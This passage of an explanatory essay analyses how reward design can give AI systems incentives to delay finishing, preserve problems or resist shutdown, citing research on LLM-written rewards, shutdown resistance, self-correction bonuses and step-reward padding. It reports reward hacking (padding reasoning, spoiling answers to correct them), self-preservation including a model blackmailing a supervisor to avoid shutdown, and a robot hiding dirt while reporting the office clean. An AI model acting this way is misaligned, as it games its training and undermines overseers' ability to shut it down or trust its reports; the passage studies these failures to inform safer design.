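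Removing the intermediate reward would also work in theory, but agents often fail to learn without it. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studied this trade-off with rewards written by language models. In the main experiments, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 read a description of a task and wrote a program that gave an agent extra rewards along the way. The researchers then trained the agent for 3,000 attempts and measured how often it succeeded in the last 100, repeating the procedure with ten random seeds.

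In the task DoorKey-8×8, an agent has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. Without extra rewards, it succeeded 2.3% of the time. With rewards that people had written and tuned, it succeeded every time. With Haiku's first reward programs, success averaged 58.3%, with a standard deviation of 47 points, because some programs worked almost perfectly and others hardly at all. One of the bad ones gave the agent a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles, collected a high reward and reached the goal only about 5% of the time.

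Another program contained both kinds of bonus. It gave a one-time reward of 0.2 for picking up the key and 0.25 for opening the door, but also 0.01 for every step on which the agent held the key. Holding the key for 25 steps therefore earned as much reward as opening the door. The agent's success rate in a short trial run was 29%. Haiku then revised the program in several rounds, using the results of the trial runs and warnings about likely faults. The first revision removed the bonus for holding the key, and the success rate in the trial rose to 67%. With the final version and full training, the success rate reached 99%.

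That rise doesn't measure the effect of removing the repeated bonus, because the first revision also added a reward for exploring new ground, later ones changed the size of the bonuses and penalised standing still, and the final training run was six times as long as a trial. Success after revision averaged 97.6% across all ten seeds, compared with 68.6% when Haiku received only the trial results and no warnings. The warnings told it not to add per-step bonuses, but they also covered misread action codes and bonuses that were too small.

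Better instructions at the start may be enough without further revision. Wang and colleagues also gave three models a full description of the task and advised them to prefer one-time milestones. Haiku's first programs averaged 79.2%, Claude Opus 5's 91.1% and DeepSeek V4 Pro's 99.5%. Revising them further brought no statistically reliable gain for any of the models.

An automatic alarm that went off when reward was high but success was low worked less well. It detected the walking in circles, but it also seems to have flagged useful rewards before the agents had learned to finish the task. On another task, KeyCorridor, success rose from 71% to 100% when the researchers switched the alarm off, though each condition had only three seeds.

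*ViStep-RL* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compares the two reward methods more directly. Its agents answer questions that require several steps of inspecting images, using tools and storing what they find. A program tracks the share of subgoals that the agent has completed with valid evidence. One version of the reward is based on changes in this share, so the agent is rewarded once for completing a subgoal and gains nothing extra by losing it and completing it again. The other version gives the agent the whole share at every step. In a task with ten subgoals and 20 steps, completing one subgoal at step 5 would earn 0.1 under the first version and 1.6 under the second.

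Rewarding changes raised the agents' completion rate on the 500 test tasks by 3.2 percentage points, a modest gain for such a large change in the reward for a subgoal. One likely reason is that, under the repeated bonus, the agent kept receiving reward for completed subgoals while it worked on the next one, so it lost nothing by moving on. The agent on the ladder, by contrast, had to give up its reward to continue. A repeated bonus does the most harm when finishing the task ends the bonus.

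An agent rewarded only once for each milestone can still collect all those rewards and stop before finishing the task. *What Broke & Why (2026)*, a practitioner's guide to training language models, warns that a model rewarded for filling in a field on a web form will learn to fill in fields without ever submitting the form. It advises rewarding steps only when the model reaches the real goal. *LexiHorizon (2026)* applies this rule to a system that searches for answers. The system gets a bonus for each search, up to 30 searches, multiplied by the reward for its final answer, so a wrong answer earns no bonus. This removes the incentive to search forever but leaves a small incentive to prolong the work. A system that finds the right answer on its third search can still earn more by making another 27, unless it incurs a separate penalty for repetition.

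## Solutions that end the system's own operation

A robot can have a reason to leave an office dirty even when nothing is wrong with its reward for cleaning. Suppose an office owner rents a robot after building work and gives it a single reward B when the office is clean. The robot cannot earn B twice, so it gains nothing from making new messes, and it earns nothing for partial progress. It also earns a small reward w for each step it spends carrying post between desks. Once the office is clean, the owner sends the robot back and both rewards stop.

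Both rewards reflect what the owner wants. But cleaning the office ends the rental, so the robot loses all the reward it could have earned from carrying post. This gives it an incentive to leave the office dirty.

### When delay pays

Suppose cleaning takes one step. If the robot cleans now, its return is B. If it carries post for one step and then cleans, its return is w + γB. Delay therefore pays when

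w > (1 − γ)B

The right-hand side is what the robot loses by getting B one step late. With w = 1 and γ = 0.99, cleaning immediately is optimal only if B is at least 100. If B were 50, fifty times the reward for a step of carrying post, an optimal robot would never clean the office.

It would also leave the office dirty for good. Delaying by n steps changes the return by

(1 − γⁿ)[w/(1 − γ) − B]

where w/(1 − γ) is the return from carrying post forever. Whether this is a gain or a loss doesn't depend on n, and a gain grows with n, so the optimal policy is to clean either at once or never. Under the average reward per step that Marklund and colleagues use, a single payment counts for nothing over an endless run, and any positive w is enough to make the robot stall.

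The owner can weaken the incentive without changing either reward. Suppose that after the rental the robot gets an equally good job in another dirty office with probability q, and otherwise goes to the scrapyard. Immediate cleaning is then optimal when

B ≥ w(1 − γq)/(1 − γ)

With w = 1, the smallest sufficient values of B are:

| Discount factor (γ) | No new job (q = 0) | Even chance (q = 0.5) | Likely new job (q = 0.9) | Certain new job (q = 1) |
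|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 5.5 | 1.9 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 50.5 | 10.9 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 500.5 | 100.9 | 1 |

A robot that is certain of a new job will clean the office if the reward for cleaning is at least the reward for one step of carrying post, however much it values future rewards. But with even a 10% chance of going to the scrapyard instead, the reward for cleaning must be about eleven times as large when the discount factor γ is 0.99.

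An impatient owner also lowers the necessary payment. If the owner has a 5% chance of giving up and returning the robot after each step on which the office is still dirty, the payment falls from 100 to about 17. But an impatient owner will also return robots that are slow because the job is hard.

### Staying on as a means to something else

Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a system with almost any goal will tend to protect its own operation, because it can't pursue the goal once it is off. Nick Bostrom later generalized this into what researchers call *instrumental convergence*, the idea that some means, such as staying in operation, are useful for so many ends that systems with very different goals are likely to pursue them.

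*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A coffee-fetching robot therefore has a reason to stay on until the coffee arrives, but no reason to delay the coffee. A robot that wants only a clean office has no use for the time after the office is clean. Wanting to stay on gives a system a reason to preserve the problem only if it has another goal that it can pursue while the problem lasts. That goal can be almost anything, including a harmless one such as carrying post.

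Thornley also proves a theorem about agents that can compare any two outcomes, have consistent preferences and will sometimes accept less now for more later. In some cases, such an agent will sacrifice part of its goal at an early step to influence whether someone presses its shutdown button later, and a more patient agent will sacrifice more. In the rental example, suppose B is 5 and a colleague is about to clean the office, which would end the rental and leave the robot with nothing. Stopping the colleague is worth up to 10 points to a robot with a γ of 0.9, and up to 100 points to one with a γ of 0.99. Designers can't simply remove patience, because it also makes an agent useful for long jobs.

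The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that arguments of this kind establish a danger of catastrophe. He points out that a system may have many goals, and that staying on can serve one while harming another. If the system also cares about what people want, we can't predict what it will do without knowing how much weight it gives each goal. An argument for catastrophe also has to cover cases where the system's own actions would cause one, and a catastrophe would defeat many of the goals a system might have.

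His point about catastrophe doesn't help with the rented robot, since a dirty office doesn't stop anyone from delivering post. An incentive to preserve a small problem needs much weaker assumptions than an incentive to resist people who are trying to prevent a disaster. The point about weights does apply. If the robot loses d for each step the office stays dirty, because it gives some weight to the owner's wishes, delay pays only when

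w − d > (1 − γ)B

If the weight d is as large as the weight w, the system has no incentive to preserve the problem. Whether trained systems have goals with such weights is an empirical question that instrumental convergence doesn't settle.

Thorstad gives another reason for optimism, but it applies less well to the rented robot. When people ask a system to shut down, their request is evidence that something bad may happen if it continues, so a system that cares about the outcome has a reason to comply. Nobody asks the rented robot to stop. Its rental ends routinely when it succeeds, so the ending isn't evidence that continuing would be harmful.

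Researchers also dispute how a system will behave the first time solving a problem would end its operation, if this never happened in training. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assumed in 2023 that training is equally likely to produce any of the reward functions that fit the system's experience. For every reward function that favours shutdown, they could construct another by swapping the reward for being off with the reward for some state that the system can keep returning to. If the discount factor γ is close enough to 1, shutdown is no longer optimal under the new function. If there are many such states, most of the possible reward functions favour staying on.

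Thorstad finds it implausible that all reward functions are equally likely, because trained systems apply what they have learned to new cases. Someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes won't steal an albino snake either. The objection is fair, but it is less clear what a system learns from thousands of tasks that it finished promptly when it lost nothing by finishing. It may have learned to finish promptly or to do whatever earns the most reward, and its behaviour in training would look the same either way.

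In the shutdown case that Marklund and colleagues describe, the system instead stays on to keep earning reward for steps towards being switched off, such as writing handover notes. This is their three-state example with ε set to 0, because a system that has shut down never comes back to earn more. Any positive reward for a winding-up step therefore makes stalling optimal when the objective is average reward. They present the case as hypothetical and report no trained system that behaves this way.

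### Agents that work to keep their jobs

Some designers would make continued operation valuable on purpose. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* proposes managing long-running personal assistants somewhat like employees, with budgets, bonuses, promotions and the possibility of replacement. One of its theorems concerns an assistant that can work hard or slack on each task. Slacking may earn it more on a single task, since effort has a cost, but then it loses all later bonuses. If hard work earns u_H per task and slacking earns u_L, the assistant works hard when

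u_H/(1 − γ) ≥ u_L

If slacking earns 5 and hard work earns 4, an assistant will work hard only if γ, the weight it gives to future earnings, is at least 0.2. An assistant whose owner wipes it after every task has no future earnings to protect, so its γ is 0 and it slacks. The proposal is to raise γ by letting an assistant keep its memory, account and record between tasks.

The proof assumes that slacking always ends the bonuses and hard work always keeps them coming. In the model, though, hard work can fail and slacking can succeed, so the true threshold is generally higher.

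The theorem also assumes that there is always another task and that the assistant keeps its job by doing good work. If good work would end the job, the value of staying on becomes a reason not to finish. In the rental example, a bonus for long service that doubles w from 1 to 2 also doubles the B needed for prompt cleaning, from 100 to 200. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.995 has the same effect on B.

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* acknowledges that anything that makes continued operation valuable to an agent "also makes termination costly to it", and that a capable enough agent could learn to protect its position. It suggests giving new assistants little authority, checking their results through several independent channels, and making resets easy and routine. These safeguards would limit an assistant that tried to copy itself or disable its controls, but they would do less about one that worked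 slowly, because working slowly requires no authority and leaves every completed result correct.

There is little evidence so far that continuity has the promised effect. In a simulation of 3,000 tasks, removing it changed the value delivered per unit of cost by only 0.1%. In another test, continuity raised average effort by 2.2% when nobody verified the assistant's results and by 4.8% when someone did, although the theorem predicts that continuity matters most when verification is weak. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* reports this result and does not count it as support. The simulated assistants also responded to continuity only because they were programmed to.

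An experiment with real language models gives more direct evidence on whether they work to keep their jobs. When the prompt said that its bonus and continued employment depended on success, a model solved 86.7% of 60 tasks, compared with 90% without that message. The difference could easily be chance. Three of the four types of task were too easy to show an improvement, and the threat had no real consequences. Still, the result gives no sign that a model will work harder if told its job is at stake.

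### Tests of shutdown resistance

Experiments have shown that some language models will resist shutdown, but not that they will leave a problem unsolved to avoid it. In a 2025 test, which Thorstad recounts, Anthropic's Claude 4 had access to fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. This is evidence that a model can use harmful means to resist shutdown. But the supervisor had set the time in advance, and the model's continued operation did not depend on a problem remaining unsolved.

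Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran what Thorstad considers the most comprehensive study, *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (2026). They gave thirteen models a list of maths problems, and each model ran a command to get the next one. Partway through, the models were told that running the command again would start a script that shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered further problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

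Telling the models in the prompt to comply with shutdown reduced the rate of shutdown resistance to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when it was told to allow shutdown even if this interrupted its task. It fell to 2% when the model was told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

The models most likely resisted shutdown in order to finish the task, since the researchers had told them to solve the problems and the shutdown would interrupt the work. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tested this explanation in 2025 by adding clearer instructions. Resistance disappeared when they told three leading models that the way to shut down was to keep asking for the next problem. It also disappeared when they gave the reason for the shutdown, that the models would be wiped out and replaced by a more capable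 system. A model that resisted because it valued its own operation should have resisted more when told this.

Resisting shutdown to finish a task is nearly the opposite of leaving a task unfinished to avoid shutdown. In the maths test, a model could easily have done the second by delaying its request for the next problem, since that request started the shutdown script. The models counted as resisting were those that obtained more problems and solved them.

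No published experiment seems to have made finishing the task the trigger for shutdown. A suitable test would give a model the same list of problems under two conditions, only one of which shuts it down after the last answer. The model would also need something to gain from staying on, such as a second task that earns points while the model is running, because the condition for delay implies that it will work promptly when w is 0. Needless checking or an unanswered last problem would count as evidence if it appeared mainly when finishing led to shutdown. Without such a test, the claim that a language model would preserve a problem to stay in operation rests on theory.

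### Preferences only between runs of the same length

One way to remove the motive is to train a system not to care how long it runs. Ordinary indifference between a short run and a long one is not enough, because a small improvement to either breaks the tie. Thornley gives the example of an agent that can discover between 0 and 5 facts in a run of either length, and prefers more facts when the length is the same. If the agent is indifferent between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 2, it must prefer a short run with 4 facts to that same long run. Each long run can therefore tie with at most one short run, so at most 6 of the 36 possible pairs are ties. In the other 30 or more, the agent has a reason to make its run shorter or longer.

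The argument assumes that the agent can rank any two outcomes, counting ties as a ranking. Thornley proposes training agents that violate this assumption. These agents have preferences between runs of the same length but not between runs of different lengths, however good or bad the runs are. Such an agent chooses at random between a short run and a long one, even if more facts are added to either.

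The rented robot can clean now and have a short run that earns B, or stall and have a long run with many small rewards from carrying post. A robot of Thornley's kind doesn't prefer the long run even if w is enormous, so it has no motive to delay or to hurry. If cleaning always ends the rental at once, each possible cleaning time gives a run of a different length, and the robot picks one at random. With 100 equally likely lengths, it would clean after about 50 steps on average.

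The result is better if the link between cleaning and the end of the rental is uncertain. The full proposal has the agent compare its options separately for each possible length of run and ignore how likely each length is. If the owner occasionally forgets to return the robot after it has cleaned, and occasionally returns it early, a run of any length is possible whether or not the office is clean. For each length, the robot does best to clean at once if cleaning earns more than a step of carrying post. It behaves like the robot that is certain of a new job, because it ignores that cleaning makes an early end more likely.

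As Thorstad describes, Carissa Cullen and colleagues have trained agents of this kind. The agents move around a small grid, collect coins and can press a button that postpones shutdown. Training reduces an agent's reward when it keeps choosing runs of the same length, which teaches it to vary them. The researchers measured *neutrality*, which is highest when the agent is equally likely to choose each possible length, and *usefulness*, the share of available coins it collects given the length of its run. The agents scored close to the maximum on both.

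Thorstad's main objection is that an agent can score perfectly on that measure of usefulness while achieving less than it could. In his example, a run lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the button, and only the longer run leaves time to collect both coins. If the short run yields one coin, an ordinary agent presses the button and gets two coins. A neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 1.5, yet both agents have a perfect score for usefulness. If the long run yielded 100 coins, the neutral agent would still press the button only half the time and average 50.5. Cullen and colleagues recognise that their measure differs in this way from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

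How much the loss matters depends on the job. A longer run often lets the system do more good, and an AI therapist indifferent to the length of its run might end a patient's treatment too early as readily as too late. The grid tests also don't show how such agents handle a task whose completion shuts them down, because the button in those tests only delays a shutdown that was coming anyway.

### Systems that seek shutdown

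Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson's more direct remedy, proposed in *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2025), is to make shutdown the system's only final goal. People could then get useful work from the system by making shutdown conditional on finishing the work. A robot with this goal that expects its owner to switch it off when the office is clean has good reason to clean quickly. In the condition for delay, w is 0 and the whole reward B comes at the end, so waiting only postpones the reward.

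Goldstein and Robinson also argue that such a system would be safer because, if it acquired dangerous abilities, it would probably use them first to switch itself off, which would alert its developers. Their argument is philosophical, and they report no experiments.

The main objection is that solving the problem may not be the easiest way to get switched off. Thornley proves that, under conditions similar to those of his theorem on patience, an agent that prefers to have its shutdown button pressed will try to get it pressed. A cleaning robot could hide the dirt under a carpet and report that the office is clean. It could also frighten the staff until someone switched it off, which works better the more reliably people switch off misbehaving robots. The owner therefore has to check the office before switching the robot off, and needs some other response to misbehaviour.

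Training could also give the system a slightly different goal from the intended one. If the system learned to value steps towards shutdown as well as shutdown itself, it would have the reason to delay that Marklund and colleagues describe. Because the design makes shutdown the only goal, the system would have no other goal that gave it a reason to stop delaying.

Problems that come back create a further difficulty. A robot whose only goal is its next shutdown has no reason to lay a doormat or do anything else that keeps the floor clean afterwards. If the owner restarts it whenever the office gets dirty, and each shutdown earns a new reward, the robot is in effect rewarded for each cleaning. It gains from being restarted often, so it has a reason to leave some dirt where it will soon spread.

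## From incentive to behaviour in language-model training

A robot that earns a reward every time someone switches it off has an incentive to leave some dirt behind, but it may never learn to do so. The calculations so far describe optimal policies, which training rarely produces. A trained system's behaviour also depends on what it happened to try during training and which of its actions were credited when a reward arrived.

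Researchers have trained language models with rewards that favour a corrected mistake over a correct first attempt, and with rewards for each step of reasoning. In principle, the first gives a model an incentive to make mistakes it can then correct, and the second gives it an incentive to keep reasoning without finishing. Published training runs show how far the models learned to do either.

### Trying the strategy and getting credit for it

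In the usual method, a language model writes several answers to the same question, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the answers with above-average scores more likely. Training can't reinforce a strategy the model never tries, however much reward it would earn.

If the model uses a strategy with probability q in each attempt, the chance that it comes up at least once in n attempts is

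1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

A strategy with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each attempt has about a 78% chance of appearing at least once in a training run of 1.5 million attempts. But a single success barely changes the model, so the strategy has to appear many times before it becomes common. That favours strategies the model already carries out by accident. For example, a model that often makes mistakes and corrects some of them doesn't have to discover the strategy of making a mistake and then correcting it.

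Training must also credit the reward to the action that created the problem. *Credit assignment* determines which earlier actions a later reward reinforces. The office robot loses 2 points by emptying its bin and then earns a net 9 by sweeping up. If the training method credits each action only with the reward that comes immediately after it, emptying the bin gets −2 and the robot learns not to do it. If the method credits both actions with the total of 7, the robot learns to do both. Crediting only immediate rewards amounts to training with γ set to 0, whatever discount factor the designers intended.

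### Whether trained systems seek reward

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a trained system need not want reward. In his example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever the robot's network was doing at that moment, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The robot may later work out that the button produces the reward. But nobody rewarded it for thinking about the button, so it has no particular motive to press it.

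On this view, reward explains how a system came to behave as it does, but it doesn't follow that the system will pursue reward in new situations. A robot that has only ever swept up other people's dirt wouldn't start emptying its bin onto the floor and sweeping up the dirt again just because it found out that this earns more reward.

Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, argued for the opposite conclusion the same year. Human evaluators make mistakes, and whenever they do, a model that aims for a high score outscores one that just does the job well. Enough training should therefore favour aiming for the score. Language models have also learned about rewards and graders from their training text. Thoughts about the grader can come up during training, and training reinforces them if they lead to higher scores. This weakens Turner's premise that nobody rewarded the robot for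 thinking about the button.

Another reply is that some systems do aim at reward by design, because they predict the reward of different plans and choose the best one. Turner has since clarified that his essay is about methods without such planning, including PPO and REINFORCE, two algorithms that researchers often use to train language models.

The disagreement over whether systems want reward matters most when a system first gets the chance to preserve a problem after training has ended. If a system preserves problems during training and is rewarded for it, the behaviour becomes more common either way, just as the boat could learn to circle in the lagoon without any idea of what points were.

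### A bonus for corrected answers

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) aims to train Google's Gemini models to find and fix their own mistakes. The model answers a maths or programming problem, is told to correct any error in its solution, and answers again without learning whether the first answer was right.

Simply rewarding right answers didn't teach the models to correct themselves. They learned to give their best answer first and then leave it alone, which can earn just as much on the training problems. Kumar and colleagues therefore developed a method called SCoRe, which has two stages. At first, only the second answer earns reward, and a penalty keeps the first answers close to those of the original model. Later, each answer earns 1 point if it is right, and the second answer also earns a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁), where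 r₁ and r₂ are the points for the two answers. With α = 10, the rewards are:

| First answer | Second answer | Reward for the first | Reward for the second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Right | Right | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −10 | −9 |

A corrected mistake earns more than five times as much as two right answers. The general formula for the total is

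r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁) = (1 − α)r₁ + (1 + α)r₂

When α is above 1, as Kumar and colleagues recommend, r₁ has a negative coefficient, so a right first answer lowers the total unless it makes a right second answer more likely. With α = 10, a model that knows the answer and gives it both times earns 2 points. It would earn more on average by deliberately getting the first answer wrong, as long as its second answer is then right more than 2 times out of 11.

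The model wouldn't have to learn this pattern from scratch. Before training, Gemini 1.5 Flash changed a wrong answer to a right one on 4.6% of the maths problems in the test.

The credit assignment removes the incentive. Kumar and colleagues credited each answer only with its own reward, much as in proposals to train a system step by step on approval. The first answer therefore gets 1 point for being right and 0 for being wrong, and the 11 points for a corrected mistake go to the second answer.

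This protection depends on a setting that another team could easily change. Suppose the training method also credited the first answer with the second answer's reward, multiplied by γ. A wrong first answer followed by a right one would get a credit of 11γ, and two right answers would give the first a credit of 1 + γ. In general, a deliberate mistake gets more credit when

γα > 1

With α = 10, a corrected mistake gives the first answer more credit than two right answers do whenever γ is above 0.1. Kumar and colleagues tried γ = 0.8, but with α = 1, and the model again learned not to change its first answer. That run can't show whether a model would learn to make deliberate mistakes, because two right answers still gave the first answer more credit (1.8) than a corrected mistake did (1.6).

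The results of the main experiments match what the credit assignment would predict, rather than what the reward totals would. On 500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, SCoRe raised first-answer accuracy from 52.6% to 60.0% and second-answer accuracy from 41.4% to 64.4%. Without the bonus, first-answer accuracy was also 60.0%, but second-answer accuracy was 62.6%. The bonus seems to have improved second answers without making first answers worse. On the programming test HumanEval, first-answer accuracy fell from 53.7% to 52.4%, a difference of only two problems out of 164.

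### When credit reaches the first answer

In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) describe a method in which the reward at the end of an exchange does affect how the model learns to begin it. A model answers a question, then argues against that answer in a separate conversation. Back in the first conversation, it judges whether the answer proposed in the objection is correct and gives a final answer. The method aims to train the model to keep a right answer when the objection is wrong and to abandon a wrong one when the objection is right. Training compares eight such exchanges about the same question and reinforces both the first and final answers in those with above-average total reward.

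Abbasloo and Cheng point out that a reward for correcting a flawed first answer creates an obvious exploit, which is to make the first answer worse so that there is always something to correct. They write that the exploit "is real and has been observed in this codebase".

This is a closer match for the robot that empties its bin than the bicycle rider or the boat, because the model creates the error that it is then rewarded for removing. But Abbasloo and Cheng report it in a single sentence in an appendix and give no rate, so the model could have spoiled 2% of its first answers or most of them.

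The reward in their main experiments leaves little to gain from the exploit. The model earns 1 point for a right first answer, 1 for a right final answer and 0.4 for judging the objection correctly. It loses half a point if it abandons a right answer or rejects a right objection. The final answer counts double if both the first answer and the objection were wrong, since the model then has to find the solution by itself. If the model judges the objection correctly and ends on the right answer, the totals are:

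| First answer | Objection | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right or wrong | 2.4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2.4 |
| Wrong | Right | 1.4 |

A deliberate mistake can therefore earn as much reward as an honest right answer, but never more. Even equal reward is hard to get, since the trained models went on to the right answer only about 4% of the time when both the first answer and the objection were wrong. A model that was hiding an answer it knew would do so more often, but it would still earn no more than if it had given that answer first.

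One of their smaller runs is a better test, though they didn't design it as one. In a comparison of seven reward schemes, one gave only half a point for a right first answer and added 0.3 for a correction that the model made itself. An exchange that was right throughout earned 1.9 under this scheme, while a deliberate mistake, followed by a wrong objection and a right final answer, could earn 2.7. The model therefore had an incentive to get the first answer wrong, and the credit reached that answer. Yet after 150 training steps, first-answer accuracy was 70.6%, compared with 71.0% under the standard reward, a difference of one question out of 327.

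The run was short and had only one random seed, so the model might have found the exploit later. A likely reason it didn't is that the exploit earns a high reward only as a complete sequence. The model has to withhold an answer it knows, resist an objection that is also wrong, and then give the answer it withheld. An ordinary mistake usually ends in a wrong final answer and a low total reward, so training discourages mistakes in general. A model that makes fewer mistakes has fewer chances to find, by accident, the kind that increases its reward.

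### Checking for spoiled first answers

Abbasloo and Cheng ran three checks for reward hacking. The most direct compared first-answer accuracy across training methods at the same point in training. Averaged over nine benchmarks, their method raised first-answer accuracy from 53.3% to 55.6% for Qwen3-8B and from 27.0% to 36.9% for Gemma-2 9B.

A rise in accuracy alone doesn't rule out the exploit, because a model can get better at a subject while spoiling some of its answers. A comparison with models rewarded only for a single answer is more informative, because they had nothing to gain from spoiling it. Those models reached 54.1% and 37.0% accuracy. If the exploit was present in the main runs, it was too rare to pull first-answer accuracy visibly below those levels.

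Another check measures how often the final answer merely repeats the objection's answer, because a model that was only copying could seem to correct itself. The rate was about 69% in a version that rewarded only the first answer, and between 39% and 42% in the versions that rewarded a correct judgment of the objection. The third check found that fewer than 2% of answers were unreadable in almost every run, so the models weren't gaining reward through malformed output. Neither check would detect a model that wrote a readable but wrong first answer and later replaced it with a correct answer of its own.

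Abbasloo and Cheng also trained both models with SCoRe, again with α = 10. They describe the rewards as "per turn, with no discounting across turns". This could mean that each answer received only its own reward, as in the original, or that the first answer also received the second answer's reward in full. In the second case, a deliberate mistake would have been worth 11 points against 2.

On Qwen3-8B, the first answers scored 55.3%, which gives no sign that the model was spoiling them. On Gemma-2 9B, they scored only 32.9%, about four points lower than with the other training methods, and scores varied much more between training runs. Gemma could have been spoiling its first answers, but the result could also be explained by SCoRe rewarding only the second answer for the first half of training, or by about 5% of Gemma's first answers being unreadable during training.

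A direct test would ask a trained model the same questions twice, telling it once that it can revise its answer and once that it can't. A model that spoils its first answers so that it can correct them should give worse first answers when it expects a second try, while an incompetent model should do about equally badly both times.

### A reward for every step of reasoning

A simpler way to earn reward without solving the problem is to keep working on it. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, on maths problems. The model earned a reward for the right final answer and a score for each reasoning step from a *process reward model*, a second model trained to recognise correct steps. To label steps for training this second model, the researchers had a larger model continue from each step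 eight times and counted the step as correct if any attempt reached the right answer.

In their experiments, the model earned 5 points for a correct final answer and up to 1 point for each step. Five convincing steps therefore earned as much as a correct answer, and the model could write any number of steps.

The model soon wrote many short steps that contributed nothing. In one example, it had to find the tenth term of a number sequence. It began with sensible headings such as "Establish formula", which scored above 0.9, then wrote single-word steps. A step with only the word "nothing" still scored 0.13, so about 39 of them earned as much as a right answer. The whole response earned about 146 points.

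This exploit meets both conditions for learning. The model can find it by accident, since splitting any sentence in two may earn reward twice, and the reward arrives at the padded step itself. Padding takes only one more line, whereas planning a mistake in order to correct it requires the model to coordinate two answers.

Gao and colleagues proposed two changes to the step scores. *Clip* subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with 0. With a threshold of 0.9, for example, a score of 0.98 becomes 0 and a score of 0.13 becomes -0.77, so no extra step can add to the total. *Delta* gives each step its own score minus the score of the next step. When the results are added up, every score after the first cancels, so the total is the first step's score however many steps follow.

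| Reward during training | Accuracy on the MATH test |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 24.9% |
| Right final answers only | 30.6% |
| Right answers and raw step scores | 11.2% |
| Right answers and clipped scores | 30.3% |
| Right answers and score differences | 30.7% |
| Right answers and both changes | 31.4% |

The figure for raw step scores comes from the first of five passes through the training data, because accuracy fell further after that. Rewarding steps had left the model with less than half of its original accuracy. Both changes prevented this loss, but the step scores then added less than one percentage point to the accuracy the model reached with a reward for right answers alone. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the strongest model in the study, training with both changes raised accuracy from 83.30% to 83.38%.

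Penalising length was less reliable. Gao and colleagues added repeated or meaningless steps to correct solutions and calculated the reward for each version. With a fixed penalty per step, some padded solutions still received more reward than the originals, because a meaningless step raises the total whenever its own reward exceeds the penalty.

### Planning without solving

If a model can lose points for bad steps, it may also learn to write too little. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) uses a process reward model trained on reasoning steps that people had marked as right or wrong. This reward model gives negative scores to wrong steps, and some of the training runs used no other reward.

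One training response shows what went wrong. Asked to rotate a complex number around a point, the model planned for three steps and then wrote a six-step solution that contained errors. Under the standard rule, a step's credit is its own score plus the scores of all later steps (here with γ = 1).

| Step | Score | Credit from the sum | Credit based on the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
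| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 (solution) | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 (solution) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 (solution) | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 (solution) | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 (solution) | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 (solution) | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

Summed credit makes all three planning steps more likely, even though the answer was wrong, and all six solution steps less likely, including the two with high scores. The model learns to plan and then stop, a failure that Cheng and colleagues call "only thinking, not solving". Stopping after the plan would also have earned a higher total, 2.71 compared with 2.54 for the full attempt. In their experiments, training with summed credit collapsed almost at once.

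This planning model stops before solving the problem because an attempt could lose it points it already has, though it earns nothing more after stopping. The model that padded its reasoning keeps the problem open because each further step earns reward. The planning model therefore has no incentive, in the strict sense, to preserve the problem, since a more capable model likely to solve it without errors would gain by continuing. Greater ability would not give the padding model a reason to stop.

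Cheng and colleagues' remedy is to judge a response by its worst step. In the strict form of the rule, the worst step and every step before it get the worst step's score as their credit, and later steps get 0. In practice, they use a smoother version, which multiplies each score rᵢ by a weight:

exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

Lower scores get larger weights. As T approaches 0, only the worst step counts. In the example, where T is 1, every step gets negative credit, and the first wrong step gets the most. Extra steps can't push the total up without limit, because adding a good step doesn't raise the worst step's score.

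With this rule, models trained on step scores alone did about as well as models trained on checked final answers, in about 30% as many training steps. But the rule doesn't by itself reward finishing. The worst step of the three-step plan scores 0.75, so the plan alone ranks above the failed attempt. A perfect solution that began with the same three steps couldn't score above 0.75 either. To reward finishing, training needs either a process reward model that marks down a missing solution or a separate reward for the answer.

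Cheng and colleagues saw other models cut their work short, with responses of a single step or none at all. They changed how they calculated the average that each response has to beat, partly to prevent the one-step responses. Their best model, which came from adding a 10% share of checked answers to the step scores, averaged 53.3% on five maths benchmarks. However, the checker sometimes accepted long, repetitive responses as correct, and these could make training collapse within five updates.

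### Coding agents

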